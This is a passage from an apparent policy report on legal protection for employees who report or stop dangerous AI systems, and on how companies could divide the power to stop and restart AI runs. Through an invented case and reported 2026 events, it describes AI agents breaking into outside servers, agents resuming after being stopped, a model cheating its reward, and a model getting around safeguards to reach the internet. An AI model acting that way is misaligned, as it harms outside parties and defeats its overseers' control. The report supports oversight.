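| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of publicly traded companies and some of their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders and certain other frauds | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | The employer, a public authority and, under some conditions, the public |

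SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was partly an answer to the complaint in the Right to Warn letter. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists, even if the danger isn't illegal. But the law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A frontier model would have to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a model evading its developer's control.

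The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter to someone in the researchers' position, because she wouldn't have to show that her safety concerns were the only reason she was fired.

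But SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. If the three researchers could show that their internal warnings concerned a catastrophic risk, those warnings might qualify for protection, but giving the same information to METR probably wouldn't. Federal trade-secret law similarly protects a person who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law, but it has no equivalent exception for giving one to a safety researcher at a non-profit.

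The engineer in the invented case has almost the opposite problem from the one the Right to Warn letter describes. The break-in is far too small to count as a catastrophic risk, and her employer may not develop frontier models. But logging in to another company's server with a leaked password is probably illegal, so ordinary whistleblower law suits her better. If she works in California, section 1102.5 should protect a report to her managers or the police if she has reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

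That section doesn't mention the other company, even though that company could end the logins by changing its password. The engineer may therefore take a greater legal risk by warning the company than by telling the police, who would probably take longer to act. Her safest course would be to ask her own company's lawyers to send the warning, and to go to the police if they refuse.

No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies, so employees have to rely on separate statutes for particular subjects, such as workplace safety and financial fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley now matters more to AI companies because Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by November 2026. The act may protect an Anthropic employee who reasonably believes that executives are deceiving shareholders about safety, but she must normally complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days of any retaliation.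 It would not protect her merely for thinking that an honestly described risk was too high.

European law protects more people and more ways of reporting. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Under the act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who reports that her company is ignoring such a risk may be reporting a breach of law. This partly solves the problem that the Right to Warn letter described.

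The directive also requires an employer to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. An employee doesn't have to report to her employer before going to the authorities. She may go public if she has reported the breach to the authorities and they haven't taken appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach presents an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

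Legal protection depends on where an employee works. Someone in San Francisco can send information to the EU's AI Office, which has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, but EU law probably won't protect her job. The directive doesn't cover Google DeepMind's staff in London either, because Britain has left the EU. They depend mainly on the British Public Interest Disclosure Act, which protects some reports of crimes and dangers to health and safety.

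### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers across the United States more consistent protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, including many people SB 53 does not cover.

They could report breaches of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, and security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5.

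The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, and someone would then have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Democratic leaders have promised more oversight of AI companies, but it isn't clear that whistleblower protection will be among their first priorities.

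Congress could also weaken existing protections. A package of AI bills from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office. None of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the final version displaced SB 53's employment provisions without replacing them, safety staff in California could lose their protection for reporting dangers that aren't yet illegal. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry, so the engineer could still report the break-in.

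## What the law says about an employee who acts

Whistleblowing laws such as California's SB 53 mainly protect people for reporting a danger. If the engineer in the invented case reports the break-in and also blocks the agents' outbound route, her employer could discipline her for the block even if it welcomed the report.

Michael Evans, an IT teacher at Bolton School in England, had permission to test the school's network. He disabled some of its service accounts from a pupil's computer to show that the network was insecure, and the school gave him a formal warning. He resigned and claimed that it had punished him for whistleblowing. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because, as the barrister Daniel Barnett (2006) explains in *when is disclosure not disclosure*, a "disclosure" is what an employee tells the employer and doesn't include the conduct around it. According to the case digest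 *Bolton School v Evans*, the court held that the warning was for "irresponsible conduct". A judgment published by The National Archives records that a tribunal had earlier ruled for Evans but found him one quarter to blame, partly because he hadn't involved his line manager enough.

Evans wanted to prove a point, whereas the engineer would be stopping harm already under way. That difference matters little under whistleblowing law, because both cases involve more than disclosing information.

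An employee who disconnects an AI system has to rely mostly on older laws, which legislators wrote with factories, mines and kitchens in mind, because laws written for AI offer little help. Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of the forty AI governance documents he surveyed. American state laws on AI require reporting, assessment or disclosure, but give no one the power to interrupt a system. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but Perez points out that it does not specify who may use it.

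### EU law when a superior cannot be reached

The EU's 1989 directive on workplace safety comes closest to describing the engineer's position. Article 8(5) of the *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (EUR-Lex, 1989) requires employers to ensure that workers can take "appropriate steps" against a serious and imminent danger to themselves or others when "the immediate superior responsible cannot be contacted". Which steps are appropriate depends on what the workers know and the technical means they have. They must not suffer any disadvantage for acting unless they were careless or negligent.

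Article 8(5) requires employers to make sure in advance that workers are able to act, as well as excusing them afterwards. A company rule that let only one manager stop a dangerous machine, and forbade everyone else to touch it while he was asleep, would be hard to reconcile with the directive. The word "disadvantage" seems broad enough to include a warning or a lost promotion.

Workers also have a duty under Article 13 to look after other people's safety, in accordance with their training and the employer's instructions, and to report a serious and immediate danger at once. An employee who acted without trying to phone anyone would therefore find it harder to rely on Article 8.

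The directive covers public and private employers in all sectors, except for some activities such as those of the armed forces and police. But a directive binds EU countries, not private companies, so an employee must normally rely on the national law that puts it into effect. Britain passed such a law while it was an EU member and has kept it since leaving.

### British law on "appropriate steps"

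Section 100 of the UK's *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it was that the employee took appropriate steps to protect herself "or other persons" from a danger she reasonably believed to be serious and imminent. Tribunals decide whether the steps were appropriate by considering all the circumstances, including what she knew and "the facilities and advice available" at the time.

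Unlike the directive, section 100 doesn't require her superior to be unreachable. But whether she could have reached a manager still matters, because an employee who ignored one at the next desk would have had advice available. The employer has a defence if it shows that her steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed her for them. Section 44 of the same act gives similar protection against penalties short of dismissal.

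The leading case on how to apply section 100 concerns Khaled Oudahar, a chef at a London health club. In November 2008, he refused three times to mop behind the fryers, saying that maintenance workers had left wires hanging out of the wall. The maintenance manager told the employer that the area was safe, and the employer believed him and dismissed Oudahar. A tribunal accepted that an employer who genuinely saw no danger could not have dismissed him for a safety reason.

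The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed in 2011. Employment Cases Update's *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd* sets out its two-stage test. A tribunal first decides whether the employee reasonably believed there was a serious and imminent danger and took appropriate steps. If so, it asks whether those steps were the main reason for the dismissal. It doesn't matter whether the employer agreed about the danger. The appeal judges reasoned that the protection would be worth little if an employer could defeat it by disagreeing. They sent the case back to the tribunal, so their ruling doesn't show that Oudahar was right about the wires.

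If section 100 applied to the engineer, her employer couldn't win just by finding the test agreement on Monday. The tribunal would look at what she reasonably believed at 02:20 on Saturday. Her logs, her colleague's reply and the five minutes she allowed for someone to object would all help her case.

Employees whose job includes safety work have separate protection. Sinclair, a track maintenance supervisor, applied a safety standard so diligently that his colleagues resented him, and his employer dismissed him over the friction (Taylor Wessing, *Case law update*, 2021). On appeal, the dismissal was ruled automatically unfair. The EU directive similarly protects workers whom an employer has chosen to prevent risks at work. These rules might cover an engineer assigned to stop dangerous AI agents, but only if the risks are to people's health and safety.

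### Whether harm to data or money counts

Danger to people outside the workforce counts in Britain. Thompsons' *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, a law firm's summary of two cases, describes a chef, Masiak, who refused to cook partly defrosted chicken because it might make customers ill. His employer argued that "other persons" meant only other employees. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected this, noting that neither the directive nor the British statute limited protection in that way, and ordered a new hearing.

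In the second case, a machine minder called McCaffrey left his night shift after a colleague shouted at him and stood over him while he tried to ring his manager. His employer argued that "danger" meant only danger from the workplace itself. The appeal tribunal thought the word was broad enough to cover a colleague's behaviour. The word would probably cover an AI agent's behaviour too.

But in each of these cases someone might have been hurt or fallen ill, and none concerned stolen data or lost money. Section 100 is headed "Health and safety cases", and the directive it comes from refers to danger to people's safety, so a tribunal is unlikely to apply it to a break-in that threatened only a company's files. The best argument for a broader reading is that section 100 uses the word "danger" without specifying what kind.

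The engineer's block at 02:20 therefore probably falls outside both laws. A second block at 03:10, after the agents started changing a hospital's patient records, would probably fall within them, because a doctor who relies on a false record could harm a patient. The case is harder when the engineer does not know what the other company's server does, since it might control medical devices or a building's fire alarms. That possibility alone is probably not enough for a reasonable belief, but a file name or error message pointing to such a use might be enough.

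A British employee who is not protected by section 100 may still have an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal if she has worked for the company long enough. The tribunal would ask whether the employer acted reasonably in treating her conduct as grounds for dismissal. An employer that fired an open and careful engineer over a $20,000 block might well lose.

### The American right to refuse dangerous work

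Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer may dismiss them at any time and for almost any reason. Montana is the main exception. Elsewhere, to challenge a dismissal, an employee has to show that a statute, a contract or a court-made rule forbids the employer's reason, even if that reason was foolish or unfair.

Federal safety law forbids one such reason. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) concerned a factory in Marion, Ohio, where a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught objects that fell from conveyors. In June 1974, a maintenance worker fell through the screen and died. Two other workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, complained to the plant's managers and asked for the contact details of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The next night, their foreman told them to work on a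 section of the old screen. They refused, and the company sent them home, withheld six hours' pay and gave them written reprimands.

The two men relied on a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* lists its conditions. The employee must reasonably fear death or serious injury, refuse in good faith and have no reasonable, safe alternative. There must be too little time for an official inspection, unless one has already taken place. Where possible, the employee must first ask the employer to correct the danger.

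A unanimous Supreme Court upheld the regulation but stressed how little power it gives employees. They may avoid the danger themselves, but they can't order the employer to correct it or "clear the dangerous workplace of others". A court may also later find their refusal unreasonable and let the punishment stand.

The Whirlpool decision offers little support to an employee who disconnects a system. When Congress passed the safety law in 1970, it refused to let government officials temporarily shut down a plant without a court order. The company argued that the regulation gave ordinary workers the power Congress had denied to experts. The court answered that walking away from a danger is different from shutting down the business. The engineer's block is much closer to a shutdown, so an employer could cite the case against her.

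Some federal laws for particular industries go further. Truck drivers and sailors can refuse work they reasonably fear would seriously injure members of the public. Railway workers can refuse to authorise the use of safety-related equipment that presents an imminent danger, which is closer to a power to stop its use. But these laws protect only refusals, and none covers software engineers in general.

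American law can also require better evidence from employees who stop work together. In Gateway Coal v. Mine Workers (1974), miners walked out after their company brought back foremen accused of falsifying records of the mine's airflow. Their union had agreed to settle disputes by arbitration, but it relied on a federal law under which stopping work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" isn't a strike. The Supreme Court held that an honest fear was not enough and that the union needed "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger. The engineer's logs are such evidence, but the law applies to people who stop working because their own workplace is dangerous, so it wouldn't cover her block.

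### When a dismissal breaks public policy

Courts in most American states let employees sue if a dismissal violates an important public policy. Typical claims come from employees fired for refusing to commit a crime, serving on a jury or exercising a legal right. The rules vary greatly between states. Texas courts, for example, recognise a claim only when an employer fired someone solely for refusing to commit a crime.

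A Washington State case is much closer to an unauthorised disconnection. Kevin Gardner drove an armoured truck for Loomis, which forbade its drivers to leave the truck unattended. During a stop at a bank in Spokane, he saw the manager running from a man with a knife and got out to help, and Loomis dismissed him for it. In Gardner v. Loomis Armored (1996), the state's supreme court held that the dismissal violated a public policy in favour of saving human life. The court thought that Loomis had good reasons for its rule, since robbers could fake an emergency to lure a driver out, but that a life in danger outweighed them.

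The engineer would struggle to use this ruling, because the court limited it to saving lives. It would help her more in the hospital example, but even there she would need a court in another state to follow Washington's, and she would have to explain why changed records put someone's life at risk.

Under American law, she may have a better claim for refusing to reopen the route at 02:50 than for closing it. If the logins are a crime and reopening the route would help the agents continue, her refusal fits one of the most widely accepted grounds for such a claim. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an illegal activity. But the activity must be illegal, so she could lose if the test agreement turned up.

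### Using access she holds and taking access she lacks

An employee who disconnects a system could also face a claim, or in theory a prosecution, under computer-misuse law. In the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, some offences concern access to a computer and others concern damage to one.

The Supreme Court narrowed the access offences in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The court held that someone "exceeds authorized access" by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases, but not merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

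The engineer uses her own login to change settings that her account lets her change, so she probably commits no access offence. This isn't certain, because the court didn't decide whether only a technical barrier puts an area off limits or whether a written policy forbidding entry does too. A policy that reserves credentials for the lead might forbid entry. In 2025, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in NRA Group v. Durenleau that current employees don't violate the act just by breaking workplace computer policies if they haven't hacked anything, but courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow that ruling.

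Her defence would be much weaker if she guessed the lead's password, borrowed a colleague's account or exploited a software flaw to gain extra powers. The same applies to using the leaked password on the other company's server, however good her motives.

The damage offence is more of a problem, because it can apply to someone with full access. Judge Gregg Costa's 2017 opinion for another federal appeals court, *United States of America v. Michael Thomas*, concerned an IT manager who sabotaged his employer's systems over a weekend because the company had fired his friend. Thomas deleted 625 backup files, diverted executives' emails to himself and prevented colleagues from receiving alerts. He argued that he couldn't have caused damage "without authorization", since deleting files and taking systems offline were part of his job.

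The court upheld Thomas's conviction, and he had to pay his employer about $131,000. The court held that an insider commits the offence if he intentionally damages a system without permission for "that particular act of damage". The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The ruling came before Van Buren, but it probably still stands because Costa treated the damage offence as separate from the access offences.

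If the engineer revoked all the agents' credentials, she would be intentionally making systems unavailable to them, and a written policy says that decision isn't hers. On a literal reading, this could be damage without authorization. Her lack of permission might even be easier to prove than Thomas's, because his company had no specific policy about deleting backups.

The two cases are very different in every other way. The court relied on Thomas's anger, his concealment and the harm he did to the system, and it distinguished his conduct from maintenance that briefly impairs a system for the employer's benefit. It also looked to the "expected norms of intended use". An on-call engineer who imposes a temporary network block under her own name during an incident is doing something much closer to her normal work. A prosecutor would have little reason to charge her. Her employer could bring a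 civil claim under the same act if it had lost at least $5,000 in a year, but it would still have to prove that she lacked authorization.

British law ties permission more directly to the employee's mandate. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, an act is unauthorised unless the person who does it is entitled to decide whether it may be done, or has consent from someone who is. The act is an offence if the person knows it is unauthorised and intends to impair a computer's operation. The engineer knows the credentials belong to the lead, so revoking them carries more legal risk than blocking the route, which the policy may not cover.

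Consent can be implied, but only within limits. SCL's *Denial of Service Attacks* describes how a man called Lennon was prosecuted under an older version of the act after his emails brought down a company's mail server. The High Court held in 2006 that a company doesn't consent to messages meant to disrupt its system just because it accepts email. The engineer could use the same reasoning to argue that any employer would consent to a block that causes little disruption during a break-in. It would be harder to argue this about revoking the credentials.

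Doing nothing also carries legal risk. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 told the US attorney general to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer illegally. An owner commits no crime if its agent logs in unexpectedly and nobody intended it. Someone who merely fails to stop a crime usually commits no offence either. But a manager who knows that the agents are breaking in and still reopens the route is closer to intending the break-ins, and so is an engineer who knowingly helps.

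### Who pays for the lost work

An employee who breaks a lawful company rule usually breaches her contract and is normally disciplined. In principle, the company can also sue her for its losses. In Lister v Romford Ice (1957), Britain's highest court held that a lorry driver who had carelessly run over his father, a colleague, had to reimburse their employer for the compensation it had paid. Employers seldom bring such claims. Few engineers could pay $400,000, and a trial would make the break-in public.

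The company would also have to show that her decision caused the loss. If the break-in was real and the lead would have had to revoke the credentials anyway, her decision arguably lost the company only a few hours of the agents' work. If the other company had agreed to the test, her decision might have caused the whole $400,000 loss.

She might answer that the emergency gave her authority after all. Under the second Restatement of Agency, an influential 1958 summary of American case law, she may do what she reasonably believes necessary to save the person she acts for from substantial loss if something unforeseen happens that her instructions don't cover and she can't reach that person. English law has a similar doctrine called agency of necessity, which developed partly from cases about ship's captains who had to deal with cargo far from its owners.

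This rule resembles the moral argument from an employer's presumed consent, but it protects the employer's interests rather than a stranger's. The engineer would therefore have to argue that stopping the break-in spared her employer a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. The rule also applies only where the instructions are silent. They may be silent about the outbound route, but a court could decide that a policy reserving credentials for the lead also covers the night-time case.

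### The necessity defence

A person who breaks the law to prevent something worse may have a defence of necessity. Courts usually require that the harm she prevents is imminent and greater than the harm she causes, and that she has no reasonable lawful alternative. The last condition matters most here, because it is hard to call a $400,000 revocation necessary when a $20,000 block is available. An engineer who never tried to phone anyone would also find it hard to show that she had no alternative.

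The necessity defence may not be available for a federal computer crime. In United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative (2001), the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise the defence when Congress hasn't written it into a statute. In England, the related defence of duress of circumstances requires a threat of death or serious injury, so a break-in that endangers only data doesn't qualify.

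Someone who acts out of necessity may still have to pay for the damage. In Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation (1910), a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged the dock. The court thought the crew had acted sensibly, but it still made the ship's owner pay for the damage, because the owner had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense. By the same reasoning, a court might excuse an employee's act and still hold somebody liable for the cost. The other company gained most from the block, though it hadn't asked for one.

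### How the laws apply to the engineer

The table separates what statutes and courts have established from what they probably imply for the engineer. A court's decision in a real case would depend on the facts and on where the employee works.

| Law | What is settled | Inference about the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| British whistleblowing law | It protects what an employee tells others, not the conduct around it | It could protect her report but not the block |
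| EU directive, Article 8(5) | Employers must let workers act against serious danger to people when a superior can't be reached | It probably doesn't cover a break-in that threatens only data, but would cover a danger to patients |
| UK Employment Rights Act, section 100 | A reasonable belief is enough, and members of the public count | The same, and revoking everything would be harder to call "appropriate" than the block |
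| US right to refuse dangerous work | It covers refusing to risk death or serious injury | It covers neither the block nor the revocation |
| US public-policy claims | Most states allow some, but their rules differ | She has a better claim for refusing to reopen the route than for blocking it |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | A forbidden purpose alone doesn't exceed authorised access | The block is probably lawful, while the revocation could arguably count as damage |
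| UK Computer Misuse Act | Permission must come from someone entitled to give it | Implied consent is plausible for the block and doubtful for the revocation |
| Contract law | Breaking a lawful company rule can justify discipline | She may not have broken a rule by blocking the route |
| Necessity | A reasonable lawful alternative usually defeats the defence | It would be uncertain for the block and weak for the revocation |

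If her employer fires her for the block, the outcome may depend more on where she works than on how well she behaved. In London she could ask a tribunal whether the dismissal was reasonable. In Texas she would probably have no claim, even if the break-in was real and the block saved her employer from a lawsuit.

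## How a company should divide the power to stop and restart

The engineer would hardly have needed a legal defence if her employer's policy that Saturday had let the on-call engineer block the outbound route. Few laws require a company to write such a rule, and the largest AI developers have published little about their own rules.

### What laws and company policies require

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. He counted a stop requirement as binding if it let a public authority order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required a system's builders to make one possible. Seven of the forty had a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

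Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law cover a system that is already operating. The others apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. Under the California act, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer disclose where its output came from, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

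Vietnam divides responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also require a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely would work in a real emergency. None of the forty documents fully explains how people should coordinate a stop or when a system may resume.

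The PAUSE Act, a California bill that never became law, came closer to a usable rule because it specified what triggers a stop and who may end it. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, a companion chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the second message in context and decided what to do.

Perez also claims that no frontier developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. The passages he quotes mostly support him. In its current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Google DeepMind would respond to unacceptable risk by withholding a model before release. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

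According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman made a related criticism in September, saying that such frameworks had focused on deploying finished models and not on their development. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that the work is safe, before large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

But Perez's claim needs some qualification. Versions of Anthropic's policy in force from late 2024 until early 2026 provided for replacing a deployed model with a less capable one if the company couldn't reduce the risk in other ways. If Perez reads the current version correctly, Anthropic has dropped that promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, even one already on the market, if its systemic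 risks are unacceptable, but each company judges for itself whether they are.

These commitments concern whole models, and executives would carry them out. They don't cover whether an engineer may cut one run's network access at 02:10.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted or delayed work several times during the year.

| When in 2026 | What the company halted or delayed | Stated reason | Who announced it |
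|---|---|---|---|
| February and April | Anthropic rolled back one model's training, then froze some training environments | In February, the model had learned to earn its reward by cheating | The company, in August |
| Summer | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment | It wanted to secure its research environments and extend monitoring | The company |
| Summer | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests | The company |
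| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models | An internal model had got around safeguards to reach the internet | The company |
| November 30 | Anthropic delayed training its next model until at least January | It wanted to improve security and alignment | Dario Amodei, its chief executive |

Press reports generally attribute these decisions to "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" without naming who gave the order. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman discussed a possible slowdown at a company-wide meeting in September. Senior executives probably decided each time, but the public record doesn't establish this.

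*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that the November delay was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it. During the delay, the company is moving technical staff to safety work and building computing systems that better protect its models from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic therefore decides both when to stop and when its own work is good enough to resume.

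It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for research on improving future models. This resembles a restart rule, but the reports describe a fixed period and don't mention anyone having to make a finding before the wait ends.

Less is public about stop authority below executive level, and much of what is public concerns software. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's new rule as an automatic pause if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, but in OpenAI's own account, staff are expected to make the pause. The difference matters at night, because an automatic pause works even when nobody feels entitled to order one. Anthropic's tool blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It isn't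 clear who may then let the task resume.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down". Ad-hoc decisions are also a problem inside a company. If employees don't know in advance who will decide, they'll lose time finding out during an emergency.

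### Many people for small cuts, few for large ones

The design below is a proposal that draws on other industries' stop-work rules and the earlier arithmetic about needless and late stops. Each company would need to adapt the numbers.

Anyone on call should be able to impose a small, reversible block without asking permission. In the invented case, a mistaken block costs $20,000, so one mistake every week would cost the company about $1 million a year. Under the earlier assumption, a real break-in does that much harm in an hour, so the company can afford to let people block first and check afterwards.

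When cutting off an AI system could seriously disrupt other work, the person deciding needs to know what else depends on the system, but the infrastructure lead shouldn't be the only one who knows. If the company keeps a list of the services that share each credential, a deputy can decide almost as well. If nobody with authority answers within 15 minutes, the on-call engineer and a colleague from the security team should be able to revoke the credentials together.

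An employee's access should match her authority. If the engineer on duty can revoke every credential, so can anyone who steals her account, but removing her access would leave nobody on duty able to act. Many companies solve a similar problem with "break-glass" accounts, emergency logins that staff use only in a crisis. A break-glass account for full revocation could require two people, record every command and alert everyone concerned. It is just as serious a mismatch when a deputy has the authority to revoke credentials but her login doesn't let her do it.

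Limiting what agents can do leaves fewer decisions to make at night. Nolan reports that Anthropic has cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. If the engineer's employer had done the same, she might have had no route to block.

### Written triggers

A rule that requires staff to stop a run when the risk is "serious" leaves them to argue about what "serious" means. The EU's AI Act has the same weakness. Companies must suspend a high-risk system they use if they have "reason to consider" that it presents a risk, but Perez notes that the act doesn't specify what evidence is enough.

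A better trigger is a fact that the person on duty can see on a screen. For test agents, a company might list these:

- an agent uses a credential that nobody issued to it
- an agent connects to an outside system that isn't on the run's approved list
- agents communicate through a channel that nobody gave them
- an agent gains administrator access or changes its own logs
- an agent resumes work after someone has stopped it

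When any of these happens, the on-call engineer should pause or block the run unless she can show within a few minutes that the alert is false. The team that owns a hacking test must therefore list its permitted targets and attach the written agreement before the test starts. With a list of triggers like this, OpenAI's responders would have known on June 27 to pause the run without first judging how bad it was.

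No list will cover every reason, so staff should still be able to make a small cut for an unlisted reason, provided they write the reason down.

### Who may restart

The person who owns a run wants its results and probably has a deadline. When an alarm goes off, the owner therefore has a strong incentive to find an explanation that lets the run continue. Someone else should decide whether a stopped run restarts, preferably someone who doesn't report to the owner and whose pay doesn't depend on the project.

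A restart officer may keep harmless systems off for too long, because he gets little credit when a run resumes safely and much of the blame when it goes wrong. The company can limit this by giving him a deadline, making him write down his reasons and letting the run's owner appeal to an executive.

Before he agrees, he should know what happened, why it happened, what staff have changed, and how they would notice if it happened again. OpenAI's restart on July 7 would probably have failed the second requirement, since its security leaders didn't yet understand the message board.

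Anthropic's experience in June is a better model in one respect, because access returned in stages after a US government order forced the company to withdraw two models. The public model came back worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around its safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the weakness justified the withdrawal, but the filter at least addressed the stated cause. A company could likewise restart test agents gradually, first running a tenth of them with limited access for a day.

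### Deputies, time limits and drills

A company should have a named deputy with the lead's full authority on duty at every hour. In the earlier example, one night run in 200 was dangerous and would do $6 million of harm before morning. If a deputy who answers in 15 minutes limits the harm to $250,000, the company and its neighbours save about $29,000 a night on average. The saving is smaller if the on-call engineer can already block the route, but it would probably still pay for the deputy. A firm with ten employees can't staff all these roles, but it can share a rota with a security contractor and keep the rule that nobody approves the restart of their own run.

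A stop made by one person should also lapse unless someone more senior confirms it. Otherwise an employee could turn a brief emergency power into a lasting one, or an unneeded block could stay in place because people forgot about it.

When a stop reaches its time limit, whether the agents restart should depend on who could be hurt. If an employee paused an agent because it was wasting her company's computing time, the pause can end automatically. If the stop protects outsiders or prevents irreversible harm, the agents should stay disconnected, and the decision to restart them should pass from the employee to the next person up.

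Drills show whether these arrangements work. Someone should phone the deputy at 02:10 on an ordinary Saturday, and an engineer should regularly cut off a real but unimportant run. Microsoft's 2022 standard for responsible AI, as Perez describes it, requires developers to document how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere. Developers can measure that time in a drill instead of estimating it. A drill can also reveal agents that keep running because nobody knew about them, as happened when OpenAI tried to shut down all work on its research model.

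### A table of decision rights

The time limit in this table is the point by which someone must confirm, narrow or lift the stop.

| Action | Who may order it | Who must be told at once | Time limit | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent or switch off one tool | Any employee with a verified account | The run's owner and the on-call engineer | 2 hours, for the on-call engineer to confirm | The on-call engineer |
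| Block a run's outbound route | The on-call engineer | The run's owner, the security team and the deputy on duty | 4 hours, for the deputy to confirm | The deputy, unless he owns the run |
| Revoke all of a run's credentials | The infrastructure lead or the deputy, or the on-call engineer and a security colleague together if neither answers within 15 minutes | The same people, and the owners of services that share the credentials | 12 hours, for the head of security to confirm | A restart officer from outside the run's team |
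| Stop every run of one model | The head of security or the executive on duty | The chief executive, the safety committee and any outside evaluators | 24 hours, for the chief executive to confirm | The safety committee, after a written report |
| Pause a model's training or withdraw it from users | The chief executive or the board's safety committee | The board, and customers and regulators where a law or contract requires it | 7 days, for the board to confirm | The board's safety committee, after hearing an outside evaluator |

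Anyone lower in the table's order of authority can still ask for a larger stop. Anyone who refuses the request should write down why, so that someone can later check whether the company ignored a good warning.

### The invented case under these rules

The engineer sees the logins at 02:10. The first trigger on the list applies, because nobody issued the agents that password. She checks the run's approved targets and doesn't find the server. At 02:12 she blocks the outbound route on her own authority, and the blocking software alerts the run's owner, the security team and the deputy on duty.

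In the earlier version of the night, she blocked the route at 02:20. Acting eight minutes sooner prevents about $133,000 of harm at the assumed rate of $1 million an hour. She also doesn't need to write a warning, wait for a deadline or wonder whether she'll lose her job.

The infrastructure lead is still asleep, but the deputy answers at 02:18. He looks at the list of services that share the credentials and has to decide whether to revoke the credentials, which would cost $400,000. The new rules don't make that decision easy. If the logins have stopped and nobody finds another route, he will probably leave the credentials alone. He asks the security team to warn the other company so it can change its password.

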